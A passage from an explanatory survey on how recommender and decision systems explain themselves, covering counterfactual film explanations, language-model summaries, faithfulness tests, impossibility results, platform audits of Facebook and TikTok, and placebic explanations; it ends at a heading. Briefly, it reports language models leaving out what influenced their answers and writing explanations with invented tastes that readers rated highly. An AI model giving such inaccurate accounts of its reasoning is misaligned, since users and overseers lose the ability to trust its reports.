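The invented recommender, where deleting two films is enough to change the recommendation, is therefore unusually simple. "You would not have seen this if you had not watched the following 16 films" is a correct explanation, but few people would read the whole list. These lists may also be longer than necessary, because the methods don't try every combination of films.

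To shorten the list, Cahlik and colleagues took up to 20 films from the counterfactual set and up to 20 from the rest of the user's history. They gave a small language model each film's genres and release year and asked for a short explanation. They withheld the titles so that the model couldn't draw on information about the films from its training. This makes the test cleaner, but it also means no explanation could mention a director or a subject such as space travel, even if the films had that in common.

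They then scored each sentence. Correctness is the average degree to which the sentence fits the sampled films in the counterfactual set. Informativeness is correctness minus the same average for the sampled films outside it:

informativeness = (average fit to the removed films) − (average fit to the other films)

Correctness runs from 0 to 1 and informativeness from −1 to 1. For film Y, the counterfactual set is A and B, and the rest of the history is C and D. "Because you watched films about space" fits A and B but not C or D, so it scores 1 on both measures. "Because you watched films" fits all four, so its correctness is 1 but its informativeness is 0. "Because you watched a cartoon" fits only D, so its correctness is 0 and its informativeness is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

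The real sentences scored much lower. Across the seven methods and three language models, average correctness ranged from 0.29 to 0.43 and average informativeness from 0.07 to 0.18. Cahlik and colleagues then trained the language models on pairs of explanations to prefer the one that scored better. This raised the ranges to 0.32–0.52 for correctness and 0.08–0.22 for informativeness. SPINRec with Qwen3 8B scored highest for informativeness. On average, its sentences fitted 50 per cent of the films that mattered and 28 per cent of those that didn't.

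A separate score for language, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged between 0.59 and 0.91. Training lowered it in 13 of the 21 combinations of method and model, so the sentences often became more accurate and less readable at the same time. Five examples from one of the trained models show how little the two qualities have to do with each other:

| "Because you watched…" | Fit to removed films | Fit to other films | Informativeness | Language |
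|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drama films from 1960s to 1990s" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "mystery and action films from 1970s to 1990s" | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "adventure romances from 1995" | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1 |
| "comedy and drama films from 1990s" | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 1 |
| "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s" | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 1 |

The last sentence reads well, and the user had watched such comedies, so she would have no reason to doubt it. But it describes the films that made no difference better than the ones that did. The sentence about dramas was the most informative, but it was the only one that failed on language.

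Cahlik and colleagues conclude that language models can make counterfactual explanations more accessible without losing their causal grounding. That seems too generous, because the best average informativeness is 0.22. Their scores also measure only whether a sentence resembles the list. "Because you watched dramas" suggests that dramas in general led to the recommendation, and testing this would require deleting all the dramas from the history and running the recommender again. A user might also want the original list, because a summary doesn't identify which films to delete.

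### Sentences learned from reviews

Many researchers have instead trained models on customer reviews, which are plentiful and each come with a user, an item and a rating. The model is trained to generate the review a user wrote, given the user and the item. The service then presents the model's text as an explanation of why it recommended the item.

Sani and colleagues object that this confuses the user's opinion with the system's reasons. A guest writes about a hotel after staying there and knows nothing about how a recommender scored it. Training rewards the model for matching the guest's words, regardless of which inputs raised the score, so the model learns to sound like a guest. Sani and colleagues collected outputs such as "the pool is nice" for a hotel and a sentence beginning "i 'm not a religious person" for a film. Many models learn to predict the rating and write the text at the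 same time, but the two can still disagree because the text doesn't depend directly on the predicted rating.

The models' sentences are also repetitive. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, 5 per cent of the sentences from a model called ERRA were unique, compared with 98 per cent of those that people wrote. Common tests don't reveal the deeper problem, because they compare the generated text with a real review. BLEU, which counts overlapping words, gives zero to a good paraphrase about watching the sunset from a rooftop bar. BERTScore, which compares meanings, gives 0.94 out of 1 to the scrambled sentence "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I."

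FIRE, Sani and colleagues' system, uses reviews as data about users and items rather than as explanations to imitate. A language model first extracts what each reviewer wanted, such as variety in the food, and what each hotel, film or restaurant offered. The program then groups similar phrases. For each user and item, it records how often each group's phrases occur in the reviews and the sum of the accompanying ratings. A set of decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the user's rating will be positive, neutral or negative. The program then uses Shapley values to find the inputs that affected the prediction most. A language model writes the explanation last, using those inputs and the predicted rating.

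A clear advantage of this order is that the causes exist before the sentence does. Using readable inputs also reduces accuracy only a little. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect, FIRE's predictions scored 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, while the best of the other systems scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63. FIRE can also explain why someone might dislike a place, for example because it is far from the shops. But it explains only its own decision trees, so a service with a large neural recommender would have to replace that recommender or find readable inputs for it.

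The evidence that FIRE's sentences are faithful is weaker than it looks. Sani and colleagues checked whether each explanation mentioned the same need and the same feature as the real review. FIRE matched the need in 50 to 57 per cent of cases and the feature in 24 to 50 per cent. It usually did better than its rivals, although a system called PRAG equalled it on needs for restaurants and beat it on features, by 29 per cent to 26. But this test again uses the review as the right answer. If FIRE predicted that a guest would like a hotel for its location, and the guest then praised the buffet, an explanation that faithfully gave location as the reason would be marked wrong.

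The last step can also add something that wasn't in the calculation. Shapley values give each input a separate number and don't show that a particular feature met a particular need. The language model has instructions to connect the two, so it does, even when they are unrelated. In one explanation, the model wrote that an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms would match the guest's expectations for "convenient dining".

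### True statements that contradict the user's tastes

An explanation can describe a film accurately and still give a reason that doesn't suit the person reading it. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a viewer who likes warm, comforting films and is recommended a prison drama with a hopeful theme. The system accurately praises the film's realistic depiction of suffering, but this viewer has always avoided films that depict suffering.

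Wang calls this a preference-inconsistent explanation and measures it separately from factual error. A program extracts the features an explanation mentions. A feature is a factual error if the item doesn't have it. It is inconsistent with the user's preferences if the user has never praised it and it isn't similar enough to things the user has praised, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 as the cut-off. The second test only estimates taste, and it may penalise a feature the user would have enjoyed discovering.

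Factual errors can be much less common than mismatches with the reader's preferences. G-Refer looks up facts in a knowledge graph before a language model writes the text. Of the features it mentioned for books, 11 per cent contained factual errors and 46 per cent were inconsistent with the reader's preferences. For restaurants and other businesses on Yelp, the figures were 19 and 55 per cent. Wang attributes the problem to very general facts, which tend to dominate the search because they have many links in the graph.

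Wang's own system, PURE, filters the facts before passing them to the language model. It searches for paths of up to three links between the item and things the user liked, gives lower scores to general facts, and chooses five paths that don't repeat each other. This reduced the share of inconsistent explanations to 17 per cent for books and 12 per cent for Yelp. For a reader of *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables*, G-Refer recommended the novel *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine* for its picture of modern office culture, while PURE described a socially awkward woman who slowly opens up to others. In 450 comparisons with two rival systems, people preferred PURE's explanations 52 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the rival and the type of item.

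PURE's explanation would promote the book better. For accountability, agreement with the user's preferences belongs with plausibility, though Wang also presents it as part of faithfulness. Suppose the user watched space films A and B, hated both and gave them one star. The invented recommender counts only what she watched, so it still shows her Y. The explanation "Because you watched films about space" would be faithful even though it contradicts her tastes, and she could learn from it that the service ignores her ratings. A system that chose only reasons she liked might mention a love story in Y instead, and she would not learn that her ratings were ignored.

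### Recommenders that write out their reasoning

If a language model makes the recommendation itself, it can write down its reasoning first, and the service can show that text to the user. The survey of trustworthy recommendation by Wang and colleagues describes models that infer a person's tastes from reviews, or identify an item's important qualities, before making a judgement. The text may not describe how the model reached its choice, even though this approach seems to remove the step from numbers to words. The tests with hints showed that language models often leave out what influenced their answers.

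Some systems convert the written reasoning into numbers and feed these to a conventional recommender as one of the inputs to the score. This makes the reasoning easier to test, because an engineer can change "likes slow, quiet films" to "likes fast films" and see whether the recommendation changes. If it stays the same, the phrase probably wasn't the reason for it. A change would show that the phrase had an effect, but not how the recommender weighed it against everything else.

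Wang and colleagues also warn that training on personal data can make explanations one-sided. A model may learn to mention only an item's good points because users find them more appealing. Even if every statement were true, the user would get a poor idea of what she was about to buy. The researchers suggest rewarding objectivity during training.

### Language models as judges of explanations

Asking people to rate thousands of explanations is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to rate them too. Wang and colleagues cite work that found the models accurate, reproducible and cheap. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution.

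The study used a film recommender that follows paths through a knowledge graph, so the actual reason for each recommendation was available. A typical path ran from *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, through the drama genre to *Dark Water*. A language model then wrote 18 versions of the explanation for each of 989 recommendations. It received only the path for the baseline version. For some others, it received nothing about the user or the path and made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Fourteen language models rated all the versions from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness, and 216 people rated a sample from five versions.

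People gave the baseline the lowest average rating, 3.12. They gave the highest, 3.63, to a version whose writer had no information about the user or the path but was instructed to address a layperson and increase transparency. The language models also rated the baseline lowest, at 2.61, and gave this uninformed version 3.55. Their highest rating, 3.58, went to a version whose writer had the user's history but not the path. Both people and models therefore rated explanations that could have reported the system's reasons only by luck above the baseline, which did report them.

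The study's design partly explains this result. Participants were imagining themselves as someone else, so an invented taste was harder to spot than it would have been in an explanation of their own recommendations. The baseline was also short, at about 28 words, and both people and models tended to rate longer explanations higher. "You watched *Interstellar*, which is a drama, and so is *Dark Water*" is a weak reason, and perhaps people were right to find it unsatisfying. An operator that chose its wording by these ratings would still end up with the invented version.

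The models were not very consistent judges either. When Wardatzky and colleagues repeated the same request with a little randomness switched on, eight of the 14 models gave identical ratings less than half the time. The model closest to the human ratings, Grok 4.1 Fast, had an agreement score of 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But people barely agreed with each other, at 0.04 to 0.11, so no judge could have matched them all. Larger models matched the human ratings better than smaller ones, and Wardatzky and colleagues think some models could help narrow down a long list of designs before a study with real users.

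They recommend checking the facts separately, because neither people nor models reliably noticed untrue explanations. A language model may be more useful for this narrower job if it receives the recorded cause along with the sentence. It could then check whether the sentence names *Interstellar* and the drama genre, and whether it adds any film or preference that isn't in the path.

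## Whether the stated reason is the real one

A language model can catch an invented film by comparing an explanation with the recorded cause of a recommendation, but it can't tell whether the recorded cause was right. That requires an experiment on the recommender. Usually, the tester removes the films named in the explanation from the user's history and has the recommender score everything again. If those films drove the recommendation, the recommended film's score and rank should fall. The tester can also keep only the named films, to see whether they are enough to produce the recommendation.

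### Four measures of faithfulness

Barkan and colleagues, who developed SPINRec, use four measures based on these experiments:

DEL = (score without the named films) / (score with the full history)

INS = (score with only the named films) / (score with the full history)

POS = 1 if the recommended film stays in the top K without the named films, and 0 if it drops out

CDCG = 1 / log₂(1 + the recommended film's rank without the named films)

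A faithful explanation should have a high INS and low values on the other three. Averaged over many users, POS is the share of recommendations that remain after the deletion. CDCG is 1 if the film stays in first place, 0.63 if it falls to second and 0.50 if it falls to third, so it reflects small falls that POS does not.

In the invented recommender, Y scores 0.70 with the full history. Suppose that the rival film Z again scores 0.55 whatever the user has watched, and let the cut-off of 0.50 stand in for the top K. Three possible explanations then score as follows:

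| Films named | DEL | INS | POS | CDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both space films) | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.63 |
| A and C (one space film and the romance) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| D (the cartoon) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1 | 1.00 |

Deleting A and B lowers Y's score from 0.70 to 0.30, so Y drops out and falls behind Z. Deleting A and C lowers it only to 0.60, and Y keeps its place. Naming A and B therefore scores better on three of the measures. Naming A and C scores better on INS, because a history of just those two films still gives Y the full 0.70, while A and B alone give 0.60. The results differ because the films Y needs to keep its place are not the same as the films that are enough to reproduce its score.

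The cartoon's INS of 0.29 comes entirely from the 0.20 that Y scores with an empty history. Any film that scores high with an empty history would do well on INS, no matter what the explanation named.

### Ten methods compared

Barkan and colleagues tested ten methods on three recommenders. The simplest multiplies lists of learned numbers. Another, an autoencoder, compresses each history and then reconstructs it, and the last combines multiplication with a neural network. In one test, the researchers deleted items step by step, starting with those that each method ranked highest, and averaged the results over the steps. These are some of the POS results for the top five on MovieLens 1M, where lower is better:

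| Method | Learned numbers | Autoencoder | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (approximate) | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.501 |
| ACCENT | 0.707 | 0.483 | 0.306 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |

SPINRec ranked first or tied for first on all four measures in this test, on both MovieLens and Yahoo Music. The approximate Shapley values did worse than cosine similarity on all three recommenders, even though cosine similarity is calculated without using the recommender. ACCENT also did worse than cosine similarity here, yet it needed the fewest deletions of the seven methods that Cahlik and colleagues compared on the same dataset. A method's ranking evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the test.

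SPINRec generates several explanations and keeps the one that tests best. On the autoencoder, most of its lead comes from this step. Without it, SPINRec scored 0.236, about the same as FIA.

Users usually see only one or two reasons for a recommendation. On MovieLens, Barkan and colleagues deleted the two films that SPINRec, the best method in this comparison, ranked as most influential. The recommended film's score fell by 3 to 19 per cent, depending on the recommender, and the film stayed in the top five in 86 to 98 per cent of cases. After four deletions, it stayed there in 64 to 91 per cent. On Yahoo Music, recommendations stayed in the top five in 69 to 74 per cent of cases after two deletions and in about half after four. If a film service listed SPINRec's top two films under "Because you watched", most users would have received the same recommendation without having watched them.

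In the opposite experiment, where the history contained only SPINRec's top two films, the autoencoder gave the recommended film 3.6 times its original score on average. INS therefore doesn't measure the share of a score that the named films account for. Cosine similarity ranked third of the ten methods on INS, but sixth on POS for the top five after two deletions.

### What deleting films cannot show

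The autoencoder's result may reflect the artificial histories more than the films. A recommender learns from real people's histories, and if a tester cuts a history of 95 films down to two, the shortened history may resemble none of them. Training then puts little constraint on how the recommender scores it. A large change in score could mean that the named films mattered, or only that the altered history was unusual.

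An operator could also exploit this. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that the creator of a system can change how it treats unrealistic inputs without changing any decision about a real person. Many explanation methods rely on such inputs, so the explanations would change too.

Even a trustworthy benchmark gives only averages, so a user who learns that her service's explanations have an average DEL of 0.5 still doesn't know whether her own explanation is good. Someone has to run the experiment on her own history to find out.

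### What an attribution leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of the mathematical conditions that make Shapley values seem promising offer much less protection than people assume. Meeting those two conditions is therefore not enough to justify skipping the extra work of testing an explanation.

A method is complete, in their sense, if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for a comparison group, the baseline. It is linear if each input gets the attribution it would get on its own whenever the model just adds up separate effects of its inputs. Shapley values satisfy both conditions, and so do integrated gradients, the path technique that SPINRec adapts.

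Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone, and the baseline is a person earning £20,000, who scores 0.30. An applicant earning £40,000 scores 0.60. Any complete method must attribute 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 to her income. The score might rise steadily with income, so that earning slightly more would help her, or it might climb to 0.70 at £35,000 and then fall, so that earning slightly more would hurt her. The attribution is 0.30 in both cases, so she can't tell from it which model she is facing.

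The theorem generalises this. Imagine that a user applies some rule to an attribution to decide between two possibilities, such as "more income would help" and "more income would hurt". Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all the models where the first is true, that the rule gets it right, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. For any complete and linear method, and any rule,

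specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does as well as this, with 0.5 for each.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the person's actual value, with some of the baseline lying further away. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near that person and another way elsewhere, as neural networks are. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that models trained on real data are this misleading.

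In experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

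They suggest instead defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times, for example to check whether a 5 per cent change in any of ten inputs would move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 queries would catch over 90 per cent of such cases without any false alarms. Running that many queries is practical for an operator, but hardly for a customer.

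As stated, the theorem doesn't cover a history that records only whether each film was watched, because such a record can't show a film being watched "slightly more". But the problem still arises, because Shapley values alone don't show whether deleting film A would remove Y. Finding out requires deleting A and checking whether Y disappears.

### Several true explanations of one decision

Retraining a model can change its explanations even if its decisions barely change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A stable ranking stays the same after retraining, and a complete one ranks every input, which differs from Bilodeau's use of "complete".

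If two inputs carry much the same information, some equally good models will rely more on the first and others more on the second. A ranking of inputs by importance that is faithful to each model must then order the two differently from one model to another, so it isn't stable. For example, if a lender trains a credit model 20 times with different random seeds, income may be the top factor in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio in the rest. Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

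This result concerns an input's overall importance to a model, not its role in one person's decision, and each ranking may correctly describe the model it came from. The proposed remedy is to average each input's importance over at least 25 models and report a tie between inputs that the average can't separate. This is a sensible way to study which inputs are useful, but if only one of the 25 models refused an applicant, the average may not reflect the reasons for her refusal.

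Different methods can also disagree about one decision by one model, as they did about film Y. Bordt and colleagues applied four of them to one person's result from a model that predicts income from 12 facts. One of two versions of Shapley values gave the first fact a large role, while a method based on counterfactuals put most weight on the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every person. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one type of model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.

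This variety of explanations is useful in what Bordt and colleagues call a cooperative setting, such as a company debugging its own model, because everyone wants the most informative explanation. But when a bank has refused a loan and the applicant may sue, the bank has a reason to look for the explanation least likely to cause it trouble. It can choose the explanation method and its settings, and it may also choose which people the applicant is compared with. In a constructed example, comparing a person only with their own group, rather than with the whole population, moved almost all the attribution from one input to another. The bank can also choose between equally accurate models that produce different explanations. On a breast cancer dataset, one type of model had many counterfactual explanations that changed a single measurement, while another with a similar error rate had none.

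The bank can do all of this without lying, and a judge would struggle to show that any one of its choices was improper. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, which is plausible if a reason means one number for each input. But an explanation can still be false. Anyone who can query the model can check, for example, whether an applicant would have got the loan with £10,000 more income. The bank's freedom is mostly in choosing which of many true statements to send.

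Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the operator's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women. This is good advice for a regulator, but an applicant usually can't query the system, so the explanation may be the only evidence she has.

### The bouncer problem

An operator willing to lie can hide the real reason even more easily. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their white shoes. Someone who is wearing white shoes and hears this only once can't show that it is false.

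They prove the equivalent for a service that makes yes-or-no decisions. The service first decides a customer's case using a forbidden feature, such as age. It then constructs a second model that ignores age but reaches the same decision for her, and explains that model instead. The explanation fits her details and her result. Such a substitute always exists, because each rule must answer yes or no, and half of all possible rules that ignore the forbidden features give the same answer for her.

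A service that uses a decision tree can hide its use of a customer's age with a few lines of code. It copies the tree, deletes every question about age, and keeps the branches that this customer's age would have led to. The remaining tree gives the same decision for this customer and contains no questions about age.

Explanations can expose the lie if they contradict each other. If the bouncer turns one person away for white shoes and then admits somebody with the same shoes, the shoes weren't the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan show that a discriminating service must treat at least one such pair of people differently, but finding one may take a long time. They trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data and replaced four of each applicant's features with those of other applicants. The features were age, employment, foreign status, and sex and marital status, which counted as one.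 Changing all four at once altered the decision in 4.25 per cent of cases, and changing only sex and marital status altered it in 0.27 per cent. By their estimate, to be 99 per cent confident that a service didn't discriminate, someone would have to test 160 pairs for all four features together, and 2,555 for sex and marital status alone. A service could also block anyone who sent so many queries.

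False explanations are harder still to detect when they are given for recommendations. Le Merrer and Trédan note that their check for contradictions doesn't carry over, because a service can recommend both Y and Z to the same user, while a club either admits a person or doesn't. If one viewer of the cartoon gets Y and another doesn't, the service can reply that other films ranked higher for the second viewer.

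A user can try to test the stated reason by deleting the film that the service named. Suppose the service falsely names D, the cartoon, and Y is still recommended after she deletes it. She may rightly suspect a lie. But Y would also have stayed if the service had truthfully named A, one of the space films, and she had deleted that, because B earns the same bonus. To tell a false reason from a true one, she would have to try deleting combinations of films, and the recommender would have to stay the same while she did.

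Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users could pool their observations, or that researchers could develop cryptographic proofs that an explanation came from the model in use.

### Audits of Facebook and TikTok

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by controlling part of the system themselves. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, presented in 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues studied Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button by buying advertisements aimed at volunteers who had installed their browser extension. Because they had chosen the audience for each advertisement, they knew what a correct explanation of the targeting would contain.

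Researchers ran 135 ad campaigns on Facebook, of which 96 reached at least one volunteer, and collected 254 explanations from 14 people. In 79 campaigns they selected users by two or three characteristics at once. Facebook never named more than one of these, although every recipient had them all. If the characteristics were of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook always named the more common one. For example, 915 million users were interested in video games and 659 million in photography, so an advertiser who targeted people interested in both would appear to want people interested in video games.

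Andreou and colleagues suggest that an advertiser could hide sensitive targeting by adding a characteristic that nearly everybody shares, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, because Facebook would probably name that one in its explanation instead of the sensitive one. They didn't find any advertiser doing so.

Some explanations also gave reasons that didn't exist. In 65 campaigns the researchers selected no location, but every explanation said that they might want to reach people living in or near a certain place, which was the recipient's current location. The word "might" kept this from being strictly false, but Andreou and colleagues call it misleading. There were few volunteers, but a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that explanations were sometimes incomplete. Andreou and colleagues also examined Facebook's page listing what it had inferred about each user, and found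 it incomplete and often vague. They didn't study how Facebook decided which of many eligible advertisements to show.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, studied the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. They used automated accounts so that they could compare TikTok's explanations with a complete record of what each account had done. TikTok told an account that had never commented "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of its recommended videos. It also always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country.

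TikTok's false claims that users had commented on similar videos are a cruder failure than the one Le Merrer and Trédan describe. Their dishonest service describes the customer correctly, because she would notice if it didn't. A TikTok user who never comments could have spotted this error on their own. It may have been a fault in how TikTok matched videos to a fixed list of reasons, since a company that wanted to mislead people would probably choose something less obvious. Whatever the cause, "You commented on similar videos" can't have been the reason for those recommendations.

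Both audits describe services that have since changed. By early 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, was encouraging advertisers to let its AI find an audience for them. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, asked 201 Facebook users to collect advertisements and Facebook's explanations for them in three rounds about a week apart. Most explanations for plainly local advertisements mentioned no specific location, even though location seemed to matter. In the earlier study, Facebook had instead suggested locations that the advertiser never chose.

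Castleman and Korolova think the new targeting is responsible. Facebook designed its explanations to report the categories an advertiser selected, and an advertiser who leaves the selection to the AI may have chosen nothing specific. Their study didn't compare AI-targeted advertisements with others, so this remains a plausible hypothesis. In 2023, Meta added a section to the explanations on the user's own activity, which it produces with machine-learning models similar to those that help choose the advertisements. The section could cover more of the real causes, but it is harder for an outsider to check than an advertiser's list of categories.

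Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier studies of how TikTok's recommendations respond to users, but not the test of its explanations. The work took about nine person-months, partly because the website had changed. They found that the results of one-off audits often hold only for a short time. Data they requested from TikTok also suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of their automated accounts' likes and follows, which is a reason for caution about audits that measure how much a like matters. But it doesn't justify TikTok's explanations in the 2024 study, because the account had made no comments for TikTok to record or ignore. More recent work, such as *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), has tested TikTok's controls over the feed.

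### Models simple enough to read

If an operator can choose among explanations that users can't check, one answer is to require models that need no separate explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that a society unwilling to give operators any discretion must ban opaque models and use ones that people can read. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, although they knew of no research that had tested this with an operator who wanted to mislead. They also accept that a ban might hold back innovation.

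The proposal is strongest for something like a loan decision based on 20 facts. An adviser could use a short scoring table to see exactly where the applicant lost points, and the bank would have no choice of method.

Large recommenders give up more to be explainable by design. Cheng and colleagues observed that systems built this way generally predict less well. Barkan and colleagues add that designs based on readable features, such as price or colour, need structured information about every item and don't extend easily to services that have only click data. FIRE lost very little accuracy by using readable inputs, but it had detailed reviews to work from and didn't have to rank thousands of titles for every request. An operator could reasonably reply that making a feed readable would make it worse, and that few people need to audit a film recommendation.

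That response is weaker for the rules an operator applies after scoring. A multiplier that cuts the score of certain replies, or a rule that promotes the company's own products, is already simple enough to read. Publishing either wouldn't make any prediction less accurate, although it might help people game the ranking.

Readable models can also give unstable explanations. Caraker and colleagues show that their result applies to Lasso, which produces short linear formulas by giving many inputs a weight of zero. If two inputs are correlated, Lasso may give all the weight to one, and retraining may shift it to the other. A customer who fully understands the formula could still be given a different main reason after the model is retrained.

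A readable model doesn't prove that the operator uses it. The substitute models in Le Merrer and Trédan's example are decision trees, which anyone can follow. An examiner would still have to put past cases through the published model and check that its answers match the original decisions.

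## What explanations do to the people who read them

Readers may learn nothing from a true explanation and still be pleased by a false one. A viewer who reads "Because you watched A" beside film Y might understand the recommender better, make a better choice, feel more satisfied with the service, trust its next suggestion or press play. These effects are easy to confuse because people can say the explanation worked in any of these cases.

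Each needs its own test. A researcher could test whether the viewer understands by asking her what would happen if she deleted A from her history. The right answer is that Y would still be recommended, because the other space film, B, is enough. To find out whether the explanation helped her choose, the researcher would compare what she expected of Y with what she thought after watching it. Questionnaires can measure satisfaction and trust, though trust also shows in whether she follows later recommendations. Persuasion is the easiest to measure, since the service already records what she plays.

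### Wanting to see a film and being glad of it

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) studied a recommender that predicts a user's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. They asked 78 users of the MovieLens website to imagine a free evening for which the site had recommended a film. Each person saw 21 versions of the recommendation, each with a different explanation and without the film's title, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go and see it.

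A simple bar chart of how similar users had rated the film, grouped into good, neutral and bad, scored highest, averaging 5.25. The second-best explanation, at 5.19, was a statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80 per cent of the time. That is a reason to trust the site, but it doesn't explain why the site picked this film. Versions with no extra information scored about 4.5. Some explanations scored lower, including a detailed graph of the similar users and their ratings, at 4.36.

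All these numbers measure persuasion. Herlocker and colleagues also ran a field test with 210 users and found that explanations made no significant difference to how often people chose films well. Yet 86 per cent of those surveyed wanted the site to add explanations.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, argued that a good explanation should let people predict their own opinion of an item, whether or not it makes them want it. They had 34 people rate books twice, first from the explanation alone and then after trying the book, and calculated

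gap = (rating from the explanation) − (rating after trying the book)

A positive gap means that the explanation led the user to overrate the book. One kind of explanation listed words from the book's description that matched books the user had liked. Another listed the user's past ratings that had most affected the recommendation, found by leaving out one rating at a time. For both, the average gap was close to zero. The third kind, a bar chart of similar users' ratings much like the winner of the MovieLens study, led people to overrate books by about 0.24 points on a five-point scale.

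The bar chart was the most persuasive design in one experiment and the most misleading in the other. The evidence is limited because participants "tried" a book by reading its Amazon page, which exists to sell it. An average gap of zero can also result from large errors that cancel out. But comparing ratings before and after trying the book is still a much better test than counting clicks, which would probably have led a service to keep the bar chart.

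*How should I explain?* (Gedikli, Jannach and Ge, 2014) compared ten kinds of explanation on several of these effects at once. Tag clouds, which display words describing the item and print the more important ones larger, were particularly good at making the system seem transparent and at satisfying users, even though they took more mental effort to read. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that people always prefer whatever is quickest to take in. But the tag clouds increased transparency as users perceived it, and someone can feel that a system is transparent without being able to say what it would do if her history changed.

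Language models make that feeling easy to produce. In the 2026 study by Wardatzky and colleagues, people gave their highest ratings to explanations written without any knowledge of the user or the system's reasons. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their judgments improved when the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect how confident the model was, so developers can partly correct this problem.

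### Explanations with nothing in them

If an explanation can raise trust without informing anyone, does its content matter? The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues tested this on people queuing for a library photocopier. When a stranger asked to go first with five pages, 60 per cent agreed. When the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information, 93 per cent agreed, almost the same as the 94 per cent who agreed when the stranger claimed to be in a rush. When the stranger had 20 pages to copy, the uninformative reason worked no better than giving no reason.

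*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) repeated the idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least and preferred to avoid it if that wouldn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

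One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group learned that the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs and other values, and how certain it was of each recommendation. These are the numbers of people in each group of ten who agreed with three statements, followed by the number who chose the salad:

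| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The algorithm provides truthful information" | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The third row is the most worrying. Eight people felt they understood the algorithm after reading sentences that contained no information about it, and all the participants had a background in IT.

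With ten people per group, small differences such as eight against six mean nothing, and Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically. The salad result has another weakness. The empty version told users that they would get the best result with the recommended meal, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Besides giving an empty reason, this promised a better result, and the group without explanations received no such promise. The four people who chose salad after reading the empty version said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have swayed them more than the empty reason did.

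The stakes were also low. Responses to Langer's 20-page request suggest that people examine a reason more closely when agreeing would inconvenience them. Eiband and colleagues recommend testing empty explanations in settings such as medicine, and comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none in future studies. Otherwise, a researcher who finds that an explanation raised trust can't tell whether people responded to its content or only to being given one.

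### When the result is disappointing or wrong

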